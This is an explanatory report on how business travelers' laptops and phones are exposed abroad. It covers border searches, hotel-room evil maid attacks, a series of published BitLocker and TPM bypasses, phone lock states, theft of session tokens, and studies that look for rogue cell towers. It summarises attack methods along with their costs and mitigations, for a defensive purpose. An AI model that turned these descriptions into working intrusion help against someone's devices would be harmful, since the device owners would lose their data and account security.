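# Hotel-Room Entry, Border Searches and Device Compromise of Traveling Executives and Engineers

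## How travel exposes laptops and phones

Business travelers carry laptops and phones that hold their employers' documents and, often, the means to log in to company systems. In the office, these devices are behind a locked door and on a network the company runs. On a trip, they pass through airport checks, lie in hotel rooms that staff can open, and connect through whatever network is available. Governments have warned about this for years. The Dutch intelligence service, AIVD (2010), described the case of an executive who has to hand a laptop to a customs officer on arrival and gets it back three hours later. The executive suspects that someone has copied commercially sensitive files but cannot confirm it, because a copied file looks the same as it did before.

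### Four kinds of access

The customs officer's three hours are an example of compelled access, in which an official with legal power orders the traveler to hand over a device and perhaps unlock it. The owner at least knows that it happened. In secret physical access, someone handles the device without the owner's knowledge while the owner is elsewhere. This often follows surreptitious entry, which means entering a room or opening a container in secret. *Possible espionage during travel to China*, from the same Dutch service, AIVD, places the danger at the moments when travelers are separated from their devices, such as during a dinner or a meeting. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mobile devices and business travellers* (2024) says that in some countries rooms may be searched, and hotel business centres and phone networks are monitored.

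That monitoring is a third kind of access, through a network. Whoever runs the hotel Wi-Fi or the local phone company can watch a traveler's traffic, and may be able to tamper with it, without going near the device. The last kind is access by radio or cable, through the device's own antenna or socket. A rogue cell tower is a radio device that poses as a phone network's base station to identify, track or intercept phones. A charging point can also give an attacker access if its plug carries data as well as power.

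The four overlap. An officer who takes a laptop into a back room has compelled access, but the owner won't know if the officer installs something on it.

### Copying, altering and taking keys

Imaging, or making a complete copy of a device's storage, gives an intruder only what the device held up to that day. An implant, which is software or hardware secretly placed in the device, keeps working after the owner takes the device back. According to the Government of Canada's *Remaining cyber safe while travelling*, an intruder can use an implant to track the owner's location, switch on the microphone, intercept communications, and infect other networks. An intruder can do both in one visit. AIVD describes intruders copying the data first and then installing malware, usually through the USB port.

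The best-known way to alter a device is the evil maid attack, in which an intruder secretly changes an unattended machine so that it later reveals its data or its owner's password. The researcher Joanna Rutkowska demonstrated one in 2009. *"Evil Maid" Attacks on Encrypted Hard Drives*, a post that year on Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, describes the two steps. First, the intruder starts the switched-off computer from a separate drive and replaces the small program that asks for the disk password. Then, when the owner returns and types the password, the replacement program stores it or sends it away. Kicksecure's *Evil Maid Attack*, a page from a security-focused operating system project, describes a cruder version that requires no tampering, in which the intruder takes the laptop and leaves an identical one with a fake login screen that passes the password on.

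A stolen password or login token is much smaller than a disk image, but it can matter more because it may open a mail server or code repository whose contents were never on the laptop.

### Encryption and the first seconds after power-on

Full-disk encryption scrambles everything on a storage drive so that nobody can read it without a key, even after removing the drive from the laptop. The laptop has to obtain the key each time it starts, and a traveler's protection depends mostly on where that key comes from.

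On many machines the disk key comes from the TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a chip or firmware component that holds keys and releases them only if the startup software matches a recorded state. As the computer starts, it takes a fingerprint of each piece of startup code and adds it to registers inside the TPM. If someone has replaced a piece, the fingerprints differ and the TPM withholds the key. Microsoft's *BitLocker countermeasures* explains that BitLocker, the encryption built into Windows, then requires a separate recovery password. The registers also block a subtler attack, in which an intruder starts their own operating system and requests the key from the TPM. BitLocker ties the key to a register value of 0, and the Windows boot manager always changes that value to 1 before handing control to anything else, so the TPM does not release the key.

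Secure boot is a separate check in which the firmware verifies the signature on each piece of startup software before running it, according to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*. A textbook chapter from Safari Books Online, *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, explains that secure boot halts if anything differs from the expected state, while measured boot, which the chapter calls authenticated boot, lets the machine start in any state and records that state.

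BitLocker's default setting does not verify who is using the laptop before unlocking the disk. The TPM releases the key if the startup code is intact, so a stranger who presses the power button reaches the Windows login screen with the disk key already in memory. Pre-boot authentication prevents this by requiring a PIN, password or token before the computer releases the key and starts. Microsoft considers the default good enough against an opportunist with little skill or little time, but recommends a PIN against a skilled attacker with lengthy access. By Microsoft's own estimates, getting past the TPM alone may require opening the case and soldering, at what it calls a reasonable cost, while getting past a TPM with a long alphanumeric PIN could be nearly impossible.

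According to Schneier on Security, good encryption protects a computer against someone who takes it and then tries to read it, but not against someone who has access to it over time while the owner keeps using it. A hotel stay can give an attacker the second kind of access.

### Off, asleep or locked

A closed laptop is usually asleep, and a sleeping laptop keeps its running programs, open documents and disk key in memory. Waking it does not require the PIN that unlocks the drive. Microsoft suggests hibernation instead of sleep because hibernation saves the contents of memory to the encrypted drive and locks it. This protection depends on the PIN, because a drive protected by the TPM alone unlocks automatically when the laptop resumes from hibernation. On a Mac, according to Apple's *Data Protection classes*, protection depends on whether the user is logged in or logged out, so locking the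 screen does not remove the key to the drive.

Phones work differently, because they encrypt files under several keys. An iPhone discards the key to its most strictly protected files about ten seconds after it locks, if the owner has set it to require the passcode immediately. But it keeps the key to the default class for other companies' apps in memory from the first unlock after a restart until the next restart. The Android Open Source Project describes a similar division between a storage area that is available as soon as the phone starts, so that alarms can ring, and another, the default for apps, that opens only once the owner has entered a PIN, pattern or password. Most PINs are too short to withstand fast guessing, so phones rely on dedicated hardware to limit the rate of guesses.

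Forensic examiners sort phones into "before first unlock" and "after first unlock", and nearly every phone in daily use is in the second state, even with its screen locked. Dakota State University's *BFU and AFU Lock States* (2023) estimates that a phone in that state yields about 95% of what a full extraction would, including chats, pictures and browsing history but not Apple Mail or Health data. A phone that nobody has unlocked since it restarted yields mostly system data. The 95% figure is out of date, because the amount that can be extracted changes with each new phone and each new tool. Schneier on Security's *What Graykey Can and Can't Unlock* (2024) reported on leaked documents about Graykey, a phone-unlocking tool that police forces use. The documents showed that it retrieved only partial data from iPhones on the first releases of iOS 18, and only partial data from Google's Pixel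 9 after first unlock.

Some phones also now restart themselves if they stay locked long enough. According to Forensic's *Data Preservation on Mobile Devices*, an iPhone restarts 72 hours after its owner last unlocked it, and GrapheneOS, a hardened version of Android, restarts after 18 hours by default. This hinders police who hold phones as evidence, but it does little to protect a traveler who unlocks a phone many times a day and loses sight of it for three hours.

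### Passwords, session tokens and hardware-bound keys

Anyone who knows a password can use it repeatedly, so employers usually add a second proof, such as a code or a physical key. The traveler gives both only at login. The service then issues a session token, a stored piece of data that keeps the user logged in. In a browser this is normally a cookie, according to *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute. Many session tokens are bearer tokens, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define as tokens that any party in possession can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. Someone who copies a bearer token can therefore use the traveler's session without the password or the second proof.

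How long the copy stays useful depends on the service. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft for US federal agencies and their cloud providers, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) recommend that access tokens expire within an hour. Refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens, may last longer. They write that revoking all of one user's access tokens can be extremely complicated and, in some systems, technically impossible.

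Hardware-bound keys protect against copying because they are created inside a TPM or a small physical security key and never leave it. Software can use the chip to sign something but cannot read the key. NIST calls such keys non-exportable and considers them more secure than passkeys that sync between devices, which have to be exportable. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) says that malware can read the files and memory where browsers keep cookies, and that no software defense reliably prevents this. Google has therefore extended hardware binding to sessions. On websites that support it, Chrome on Windows can now tie a session to a key in the laptop's TPM, so that stolen cookies soon expire. An implant that stays on the laptop is harder to defend against, since it can use the chip to sign requests. Requiring the owner to press a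 button for each login makes it harder for the implant to log in unnoticed, but a session that is already open needs no further press.

### Five days away

Nadine, a fictional engineer, works for an AI developer. Her accounts give her access to the company's code and to the servers that store its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. She flies to a five-day conference abroad with her everyday iPhone and her everyday Windows laptop, which is encrypted with BitLocker in its default setting. Her browser is logged in to her mail and her company's code. She keeps her security key on her key ring, in her pocket, all week. Some employers would not let her take these devices. *Travel abroad*, the travel rules of the Dutch physics institute Nikhef, tells staff going to certain countries, including the United States, to take an empty laptop and phone, or clean devices.

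On Monday a border officer takes the traveler's laptop and phone into another room for three hours. The laptop is asleep, and the phone is locked, but the traveler had unlocked it on the plane. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2021) advises travelers to switch devices off before customs. Doing so would have made a large difference for the phone. It would also have cleared the traveler's open work from the laptop's memory, but without a startup PIN the drive would have unlocked itself at the next start. The phone has been on a foreign network since landing, and that evening both devices join the hotel Wi-Fi.

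Nadine leaves her laptop in the room safe for nine hours on Tuesday and works on it again that night. On Wednesday she visits a company where guards keep her phone in a locker for two hours. She takes the laptop to the meeting but leaves it in her room for three hours during the dinner afterwards. This schedule is well suited to an evil maid attack, in which an intruder alters the machine on one visit, waits for the owner to use it, and returns to collect the password and remove the traces. A change to the startup code should bring up BitLocker's recovery screen. Opening the case instead could leave marks, but Nadine might not notice them because she has never looked closely at the screws.

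On Thursday she keeps the laptop and phone with her. She charges the phone from a socket in the conference hall, using a cable that somebody has left there, and enters her mail password on a computer in the hotel's business centre to print a boarding pass. On Friday she leaves the laptop in her suitcase in the hotel's luggage room for four hours. In total, the laptop has now been out of her sight for 19 hours and the phone for five. She knows of only three hours in which a stranger handled them. The following week she connects the laptop, with anything that somebody has put on it, to the office network.

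### What leaves a trace

A traveler might never find out that a device was compromised. Checking a device for malware is so difficult that Kicksecure thinks throwing the hardware away may be safer. Signs of stolen tokens appear outside the device, if at all. According to Galluzzo and Regenscheid, many real incidents could be detected only by studying account activity and the cloud provider's logs.

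Evidence about travelers as a group comes from several sources, each with its own limits. Laboratory attacks show that a method works on a particular machine, but without the time pressure of a guest who may return to the room. Field measurements cover the networks, base stations or chargers of one place over a limited time. Malware investigators start from infected computers and see only the operations that were detected. Border agencies count their own searches, which makes compelled access the best documented of the four kinds. The remaining evidence consists of reports of single cases, government warnings that seldom describe the incidents behind them, and ratings by experts, some of whom may know of secret cases they cannot cite.

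Secret access to devices is the least documented kind. Cases become public when something goes wrong for the intruder, such as when a guest returns early, the intruder leaves a fresh scratch on a screw, or an unrelated investigation finds the malware. Undetected intrusions are missing from the record, so three known hotel-room cases in a decade could mean that only three occurred, or that more occurred and only three were discovered.

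## Laboratory attacks on unattended encrypted laptops

Security researchers have been publishing ways to get around laptop encryption since at least 2008. The attacks below target whatever handles the key, rather than the encryption itself. Targets include the program where the user enters the password, the computer's memory, the wiring around the TPM, and the software that starts and repairs Windows. The newest attack targets the limit on wrong PIN guesses. Some attacks take less than a minute and one can take weeks, which matters when a laptop is left in a hotel room only during dinner.

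### Replacing the program that asks for the password

Even an encrypted drive needs a small unencrypted program that runs before the owner types a password. On laptops with TrueCrypt, a free encryption program popular in 2009, this program asked for the passphrase and unlocked the rest of the drive. Joanna Rutkowska described an attack on it, the evil maid attack, in a post on the blog The Invisible Things. She assumed a careful owner who shuts the laptop down before leaving the room. The intruder starts the laptop from a USB stick, and within one to two minutes the software on the stick finds TrueCrypt's startup program and adds a recorder to the part that reads the passphrase. When the owner next types the passphrase, the recorder saves a copy to the disk, and the intruder comes back to read it or steals the laptop.

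Rutkowska tested the attack on TrueCrypt 6.0a to 6.2a, the latest version at the time. The recorder could in principle have sent the passphrase over a network, though the published version did not. With that change, an intruder who had already copied the encrypted drive would not need to return. The Dutch intelligence service describes intruders making such copies.

Stronger encryption would have made no difference, because the owner types the passphrase into a program that the intruder has altered. A second login factor does not help by itself either, since the altered program can record the final disk key once the computer has derived it. Some owners set a firmware password and disable starting from USB. Rutkowska estimated that this would add 5 to 15 minutes to the attack, because the intruder would have to remove the drive, alter it using another computer and put it back.

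Before publishing, Rutkowska discussed the problem with a TrueCrypt developer, who said the project generally disregarded "janitor" attacks because nobody should trust a machine that a stranger has handled. The developer recommended a good strongbox, and Rutkowska asked why anyone with an impenetrable one would need encryption.

Rutkowska's preferred remedy was the TPM's check of the startup code. Schneier on Security first wrote that the attack should also work on BitLocker, then added a correction that a TPM could prevent it. In December 2009 it added that a similar attack was possible even with a TPM. Rutkowska had outlined one in which the intruder installs a fake BitLocker prompt that collects the owner's password, reports that it was wrong, deletes itself and restarts the laptop. The real prompt then accepts the password. Rutkowska's view was that an owner who is certain they typed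 the password correctly the first time should destroy the laptop.

The fake prompt gives the intruder less than the TrueCrypt attack did, because a BitLocker PIN works only with the TPM in that laptop, so the intruder has to get hold of the machine again. A recorder wired to the keyboard would have the same limitation, but the TPM would not detect it because it checks software, not wiring. Rutkowska considered fitting one difficult but possible.

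### Reading the key from memory

In 2008 J. Alex Halderman and colleagues at Princeton showed that memory chips, which hold the disk key while a computer is on or asleep, briefly keep their contents after losing power. According to a history of BitLocker attacks by the hardware security company Eclypsium (2026), the contents last for seconds to minutes, long enough for an intruder to chill the memory modules, move them to another computer and read the key. This method became known as the cold boot attack.

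Computer makers responded by having the firmware overwrite memory at startup if the previous session had ended abruptly. In 2018 Olle Segerstedt and Pasi Saarinen, of the Finnish security company F-Secure, found that an intruder could rewrite the chip that stored this instruction. They switched off the overwriting, restarted sleeping laptops from a USB stick and recovered the encryption keys. Many newer laptops have memory soldered to the main board, which makes the chips hard to move but does not prevent this attack.

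Thunderspy, an attack that Björn Ruytenberg of Eindhoven University of Technology published in 2020, reaches a laptop's memory through its Thunderbolt port. Thunderbolt lets attached devices read and write memory directly, for speed, and manufacturers had added a check on which devices could do so. Ruytenberg opened the case, reprogrammed the chip that controls the port to skip the check, and then used an attached device to get past the lock screen. The attack took about five minutes and a few hundred dollars of equipment. Many laptops made since 2019 have Kernel DMA Protection, which restricts the memory that an attached device can reach and blocks most of the attack.

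Both methods require the encryption key to be in memory. Shutting the laptop down defeats them only if it asks for a PIN before it starts, because with BitLocker's default setting an intruder can load the key again by switching the laptop on.

### Intercepting the key between the TPM and the processor

Where the TPM is a separate chip, the disk key has to travel along the main board to the processor, unencrypted on many laptops. In 2019, security researcher Denis Andzakovic described how to read it there. Eclypsium reports that in 2021 the security firm Dolos Group did so in under 30 minutes with a logic analyzer, an instrument that records electrical signals.

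A researcher known as stacksmashing tested Microsoft's position that this kind of attack takes skill and lengthy access, and got the BitLocker key in 43 seconds with less than $10 of hardware (Fabio, 2024, *Beating Bitlocker In 43 Seconds*). The tool has spring-loaded pins that press against test points on the board, so it needs no soldering. Eclypsium reports that it worked on Windows 11 laptops from 2023. The 43-second time is a best case, since an intruder would have to know the model and where its test points are.

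The attack works on a laptop that was off and requires only one visit. A startup PIN stops it, and so does a firmware TPM, which runs inside the processor and has no exposed wires to tap. Firmware TPMs are now more common, but *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Technical University of Berlin, notes that premium laptops traditionally had separate TPM chips. Executives may therefore be more likely than most people to carry a vulnerable model.

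### Making Windows unlock the drive

Most later attacks don't require opening the laptop's case. The intruder lets Windows unlock the drive, as it does under BitLocker's default setting, and takes control before the login screen can block access.

Bitpixie is a flaw in the boot manager, the program that starts Windows. A researcher called Rairii discovered it in 2022. After a failed start, the boot manager could try again over a network cable without first clearing the disk key from memory. At a conference in late 2024, Thomas Lambertz showed how to exploit this by loading a small Linux system over the network and searching the memory for the key. Eclypsium says this takes about five minutes and no special equipment. Microsoft had already corrected the boot manager, but an intruder can supply an old copy, which still has a valid Microsoft signature. Microsoft began replacing the certificate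 behind the signature to prevent this, but many organizations have not finished the change.

BitUnlocker, developed inside Microsoft, targeted the Windows recovery environment, a slimmed-down copy of Windows that repairs a computer when the main copy won't start. Microsoft keeps it on an unencrypted part of the disk because it has to be available even when the main drive cannot be unlocked. At startup, Windows compares the recovery environment with a known fingerprint and, if they match, unlocks the main drive for repairs. The drive locks again if someone then opens a risky tool such as the command prompt.

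*BitUnlocker* (Leviev, 2025) describes four ways Microsoft's researchers found around these precautions. In the first, Windows checked the fingerprint of the genuine recovery software but started a different copy, which the researchers had hidden in an accompanying file. In two others, programs that the recovery environment trusted (a debugging tool and a leftover from Windows upgrades) could open a command prompt while the drive stayed unlocked. In the last, the recovery environment looked for its settings first in an unprotected area of the disk, where the researchers could leave their own settings, including an instruction to decrypt the drive.

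Microsoft fixed all four in July 2025. The French security company Intrinsec then built a version of the first attack that works on updated machines. Intrinsec's *BitLocker bypass* explains that Windows, by default, checks who signed the boot manager but not how old it is. An intruder can therefore start the laptop with a boot manager from before July 2025, and the TPM releases the key as usual. The attack takes a few minutes. Microsoft offers a setting that makes the computer reject old versions, but Intrinsec describes the procedure as cumbersome and says few organizations have completed it. Gebhard (2022) had warned of the same weakness in *Evil Maid Attacks*, noting that secure boot accepts software with known flaws for as long as the computer's list of revoked signatures is out of date.

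In May 2026 a researcher using the name Nightmare-Eclipse published YellowKey, another attack through the recovery environment. The intruder plugs in a USB stick containing specially prepared file-system records. When the recovery environment processes them, it deletes the file that opens its normal restricted menu, so it opens a command prompt instead, with the drive already unlocked. Ars Technica's *Zero-day exploit completely defeats default Windows 11 BitLocker protections* (2026) reports that this takes seconds. Other researchers reproduced the attack on Windows 11, while Windows 10 was reportedly unaffected. Microsoft released a patch in June.

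A startup PIN blocks the published version of YellowKey. The researcher Nightmare-Eclipse also mentioned an unpublished version that gets past the PIN, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft provides mitigation for "YellowKey" BitLocker bypass flaw (CVE-2026-45585)* (2026). The only evidence for that version is the researcher's word, although the researcher's published attacks have worked. In June the researcher announced another bypass, GreatXML. Microsoft had not answered questions about it when TechRepublic published *New Windows Zero-Day Claims BitLocker Bypass Amid Microsoft Disclosure Fight*.

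Once the drive is unlocked and a command prompt is open, an intruder can write to the drive as well as copy files, so a single visit could be enough to leave an implant. Unlike Rutkowska's attack, which required the owner to return and type something, these newer attacks need no action by the owner.

FastUnlock, an attack that Nightmare-Eclipse published in November 2026, uses Narrator, the Windows screen reader, to reach hidden settings from the login screen and run a program without logging in. Johnson (2026) reproduced it in a laboratory for a detection guide, also titled *FastUnlock*. Nightmare-Eclipse presented the attack as a failure of BitLocker, but the vulnerability analyst Will Dormann disagreed, because by default Windows has already unlocked the disk when the login screen appears. The program runs under a temporary account rather than the owner's, so the intruder can run code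 on the laptop but not necessarily read the owner's files. The attack works only on laptops where a Microsoft account has been set up.

### Guessing the PIN

A startup PIN would have stopped most of these attacks. A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so it is safe only because the TPM limits wrong guesses. By default, the TPM locks after 32 failures and then allows one more attempt every ten minutes. At that rate, trying every six-digit PIN would take 19 years.

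In November 2026 Werling and colleagues cut this to 20 days. A firmware TPM has no storage of its own, so it encrypts the count of wrong guesses and saves it in a memory chip on the main board. The researchers could not read or change the count, but they could copy it before they started guessing and restore the copy after each round, which gave them another 32 tries.

Many newer laptops guard against this with a counter in the memory chip that can only go up. If the saved data is older than the counter, the TPM rejects it. The Berlin team got around the counter in two ways, both using a small circuit board wired between the memory chip and the rest of the laptop. On an HP laptop with an AMD processor, the board blocked the command to raise the counter and reported success, which AMD's firmware did not verify. On a Framework laptop with an Intel processor, the team briefly disturbed the power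 supply to the Winbond memory chip until it leaked the secret key that authenticates the counter. The board could then use the key to forge any counter value. Two AMD desktops had no such counter, so the researchers only had to write the old data back.

The setup on the Framework laptop tried 34 PINs a minute. At that rate, it could have tried about 18,000 of the million six-digit PINs, or less than 2%, in the nine hours that Nadine's laptop spent in the room safe. The intruder would also have had to desolder a chip first and solder it back afterward. So the attack is practical only on a stolen or confiscated laptop, unless the PIN is very easy to guess or very short. Some administrators allow four-digit startup PINs, and the researchers calculate that trying all of those takes five hours.

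The same attack works on the Windows Hello PIN, which people use to log in after Windows has started. It was slower here because Windows requires a restart after five wrong guesses, but it could still try every four-digit PIN in 40 hours, or about a fifth of them in nine. A Hello PIN can be more useful to an attacker than the files on the laptop because it also unlocks hardware-bound keys and, at some companies, logs the user in to other systems. Someone with both the laptop and the PIN can use those keys without copying them.

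In the published demonstrations, the guessing started close to the right answer and the setup found each PIN on the 236th try, so the times for a full search are calculated from the measured guessing speed. According to The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026), AMD has confirmed the flaw in its firmware and plans to fix most of the affected processors by February 2027. Winbond has not committed to a fix, which might require a redesigned chip. In the meantime, using an eight-digit PIN lengthens a full search from 20 days to six years.

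### How Macs and Chromebooks differ

Most of this research concerns Windows, partly because Microsoft has to support hardware from many manufacturers, while Apple designs its own. In recent Macs, the Secure Enclave, a protected part of Apple's chip, handles the storage keys and passes them to a dedicated encryption engine. The keys don't cross the main board on exposed wires or sit in ordinary memory, where a cold boot attack could find them.

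Apple's disk encryption, FileVault, also requires the owner's login password after every start, so a Mac that is off behaves like a Windows laptop with a startup PIN. If the owner has turned FileVault off, the Mac unlocks its storage without a password, much as BitLocker does by default. In 2020 researchers showed that an attacker could use a cable to take control of the T2, the security chip in Intel Macs from about 2018 to 2020, through an error in code that Apple cannot update.

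ChromeOS, Google's operating system for Chromebooks, encrypts each user's files with a separate key that can be unlocked only with both the user's password and the security chip. A Chromebook at its login screen after a restart therefore has not yet unlocked anyone's files, unlike a Windows laptop with default settings. Startup begins with write-protected code that verifies each later stage. An intruder can relax these checks by switching the Chromebook to developer mode, but this erases the user's local files and shows a warning at every start.

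Neither design offers much protection when the owner has logged in and only closed the lid, or against a lookalike laptop with a fake login screen.

### The attacks compared

In this table, "off" means fully shut down. "Only without a PIN" means the intruder can switch the laptop on and let the TPM unlock the drive.

| Attack | Access time | Works if the laptop is off? | Does a startup PIN stop it? | Must the intruder return? | Other fix |
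|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered TrueCrypt startup program (2009) | 1–2 minutes | Yes | No, it records what the owner types | Yes, in the published version | TPM check of startup code |
| Fake BitLocker prompt (outlined 2009) | Not stated | Yes | No, it collects the PIN | Yes | Owner notices the failed login |
| Cold boot (2008, 2018) | Minutes | Only without a PIN | Yes, if off or hibernating | No | Overwriting memory at startup, which the 2018 attack disabled |
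| Thunderspy (2020) | About 5 minutes | Only without a PIN | Yes, if off or hibernating | No | Kernel DMA Protection |
| TPM key interception (2019–2024) | 43 seconds to 30 minutes | Yes | Yes | No | Firmware TPM |
| Bitpixie (2022–2024) | About 5 minutes | Yes | Yes | No | New signing certificate |
| BitUnlocker (2025) and Intrinsec's version | A few minutes | Yes | Yes | No | July 2025 patch plus rejection of old boot managers |
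| YellowKey (2026) | Seconds | Yes | Yes, the published version | No | June 2026 patch |
| FastUnlock (2026) | Not stated | Only without a PIN | Yes, if off or hibernating | No | None by late November 2026 |
| Resetting the guess count (2026) | Up to 20 days for six digits | Yes | Only a long one | No | AMD firmware updates; none yet for Winbond chips |

Nadine's laptop had no startup PIN. Depending on its model and updates, an intruder could have completed most of these attacks during Wednesday's three-hour dinner. If she had set an eight-digit PIN and shut the laptop down whenever she left it, an intruder could have used only the fake prompt, a recorder in the keyboard, or the PIN bypass that Nightmare-Eclipse has not released. The first two require a second visit and may leave visible signs, such as a failed login or a disturbed tamper seal.

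### Old machines and bad settings

Some of these attacks can fairly be called stage demonstrations on outdated or badly configured computers. TrueCrypt's developers abandoned it in 2014, and moving chilled memory modules to another computer is impractical when a laptop's memory is soldered in place. The researchers also worked on their own machines and could practice on the same model as often as they liked.

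Current default settings block many of these attacks. Encryption protects the data from an intruder who only removes the drive, and secure boot and the TPM stop a simple replacement of the startup program. Thunderspy largely fails on machines with Kernel DMA Protection, and TPM key interception fails on those with a firmware TPM. A laptop with the June 2026 updates resists YellowKey.

The attacks of the last few years defeat the default configuration, so the objection does not apply to them. YellowKey opened up-to-date Windows 11 laptops on the day it came out. Intrinsec's attack works on machines that have every regular update, unless an administrator has also carried out a separate procedure to stop it. The HP laptop in the Berlin experiments was a recent model that met Microsoft's security requirements for its "Copilot+" line.

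The patches also keep arriving after the attacks. BitUnlocker and YellowKey, less than a year apart, both used the recovery environment, and Eclypsium sees a trend toward attacks that need only software. An owner who relies on the default setting assumes that nobody has already found the next flaw of this kind. Microsoft's own researchers therefore recommend a startup PIN, which leaves an intruder little to attack besides the TPM.

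### Cost and actual use

Laboratory work is good evidence of how much time, money and skill these attacks require. In 2021, Dolos Group took up to half an hour to read the key from a separate TPM. In 2024, stacksmashing did it in 43 seconds for less than $10. YellowKey required a USB stick and no particular skill once the files were public. A dishonest hotel employee could now carry out an attack that might once have pointed to an intelligence service, at least against a laptop with the default settings.

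These demonstrations don't show how often such attacks happen in hotels. NCSC Ireland's *Security Feature bypass in Windows OS(Multiple)* (2026), a government advisory on YellowKey, rates laptops that often leave the office, including executives' devices, as higher risk. It notes that the flaw was not in the US government's catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. KBY Technologies' *Windows FastUnlock Lock-Screen Bypass* (2026) found no reported attacks using FastUnlock, and The Hacker News found no account of the Berlin attack being used outside the laboratory.

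These absences are weak evidence, because a person who starts a laptop from a USB stick, copies some files and switches it off sends nothing across the employer's network. Eclypsium lists a few traces that YellowKey can leave on a laptop's internal disk, but checking for them finds nothing if the intruder uses a USB stick.

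## Experiments and field measurements on cell networks, chargers and public Wi-Fi

The laptop attacks described so far begin with someone handling the machine. An attacker can also target a phone while its owner is holding it, through a false cell tower, a public charger or a false Wi-Fi network. In the United States, the most prominent warnings to travelers concern chargers, but neither the FBI nor the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has documented a victim. Courts in other countries have sent people to prison over false cell towers and false Wi-Fi networks.

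### Why phones connect to false towers

A phone looks for a strong signal and starts connecting to a tower without verifying who runs it. According to *Securing 5G Bootstrapping* (2025), this missing check is the root cause of rogue-tower attacks, and it remains in 5G. An attacker can attract phones by placing a rogue cell tower near them, transmitting at higher power than the real towers, or jamming the real towers so that phones search for a new connection.

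An attacker usually first seeks the IMSI, a number unique to each SIM card. Networks try to avoid transmitting it by giving each phone a temporary number, which they replace every few hours. But a tower that does not recognize the temporary number may request the IMSI, and the phone sends it before either side has proved its identity. A rogue tower requests the IMSI from every phone in range, records the replies and releases the phones. The owner may notice only a brief loss of service.

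The network's generation determines what else the attacker can get. 2G, which dates from 1991, does not require the network to prove its identity to the phone. Ney, Smith and colleagues explain in *SeaGlass* (2017) that a rogue tower on 2G can therefore listen to calls, read text messages and send its own. On 3G and 4G, the network has to authenticate itself with a key that the SIM card shares with the phone company. A rogue tower without the key cannot carry the phone's calls or data, but it can still request the IMSI, because that exchange happens before authentication. It can also try to switch the phone to 2G.

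5G lets a phone encrypt its permanent number (IMSI) before sending it, but many operators appear not to have switched this on, according to *5G-Shark* (2026). Forcing a phone back to 4G also removes the protection, and some 5G networks set up connections with 4G messages, which expose the IMSI as 4G does. Someone who has captured the encrypted number can still use it for tracking, by testing weeks or months later whether a connecting phone is the same one, according to *5Gone* (2026). A state with access to the phone company's private keys could decrypt the number.

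The operator of a rogue tower can read a login code that an employer sends by ordinary text message over 2G, but not messages in apps that do their own encryption, such as WhatsApp and Signal. The tower also does not give its operator the documents or saved logins stored on the phone. For most business travelers, the operator is more likely to record when their phones were in a hotel lobby than to intercept a login code.

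### Searching for rogue towers

Manufacturers restrict who can buy rogue towers, and police seldom release records of using them, so researchers have tried to find them by measuring radio traffic. Ney and colleagues at the University of Washington put $502 sensors in the trunks of 15 ride-share cars, nine in Seattle and six in Milwaukee, for about two months in each city. The sensors collected 2.1 million scans, mainly of 2G towers. Ordinary towers stay in one place, broadcast for months and use settings typical of their network, so the team looked for exceptions.

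University of Washington's *Catching the IMSI catchers* (2017) reports two unusual readings in the Seattle area. Near Seattle-Tacoma airport, the researchers recorded 2,000 broadcasts from a tower with the same properties and one whose properties would have been odd anywhere in the city. Near a US immigration office south of Seattle, a tower appeared on six channels over two months, while 96% of other towers used only one. A rogue tower imitating a real one could have caused either reading, but the researchers could not confirm this.

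The team chose Milwaukee partly because records showed its police using rogue towers about ten times a month from 2011 to 2015, but the cars found nothing there that the researchers considered a probable rogue tower. The police may have cut back by then or used 4G equipment that the main sensors could not detect, or the cars may have been on other streets. The team's location test also missed many imitation towers in simulations, flagging 53 out of 100 placed 4 km from the real ones and none placed within 1 km.

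Another drawback of looking for odd towers is that legitimate ones can look odd too, because phone companies misconfigure some and bring in temporary ones for big events. Tucker, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting IMSI-Catchers by Characterizing Identity Exposing Messages in Cellular Traffic*, instead counted the messages that make phones reveal their IMSI, since a rogue tower has to send them. They found 53 types of these messages in the technical standards. Some directly request this permanent number. Others make the phone discard its temporary number, so it has to use the permanent one when it reconnects.

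Real networks send few of these messages. In more than 400 hours of recordings from the United States and Europe, the median share of 4G connections containing one was below 3%. The share stayed in the usual range during a football game with over 90,000 spectators, and at an international and a regional airport as planes landed and passengers switched their phones back on.

The team also spent two hours in a coffee shop opposite a courthouse where a prominent public figure was due to appear. On one frequency, the share repeatedly rose to around 40%, and the timing matched the figure's arrival. The median for the visit was 28.6%, against 1.3% when the team returned on an ordinary day. If the court traffic had been normal, a difference that large would have occurred by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The test shows only that the traffic was unusual, but a rogue tower is the most likely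 cause, because neither congestion nor an attempt to block phones would have required these messages. The researchers told a national law enforcement agency, which thanked them but did not confirm the finding.

Rayhunter is a free program from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, that lets volunteers look for rogue cell towers using cheap mobile hotspots. It raises an alert if a tower requests the IMSI in suspicious circumstances or tries to push the hotspot down to 2G. In *Rayhunter* (2025), an account of the first results, EFF estimates that people have installed the program on thousands of devices. Volunteers took it to dozens of US protests and found no sign of a rogue tower. The detections that EFF trusts most came from Chicago, New York and a cruise port in the Turks and Caicos Islands, but it has no second source of evidence for those in the two US cities.

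Most of this data is American. EFF's *Rayhunter* (2026), a one-page summary, says the group knows very little about how rogue towers are used around the world. Rayhunter's 2G alert also produces false alarms in countries that still run 2G networks.

A silent detector is only weak evidence that no rogue tower is nearby. For *Devilray* (2026), Oh, Kim and colleagues obtained temporary access to a $50,000 rogue tower of the kind that manufacturers sell to police and intelligence agencies. An operator without expert knowledge can use it to collect IMSIs, estimate how far away a phone is and send texts over 2G. Without an external amplifier it reaches only 2 to 10 meters, which would cover a meeting room.

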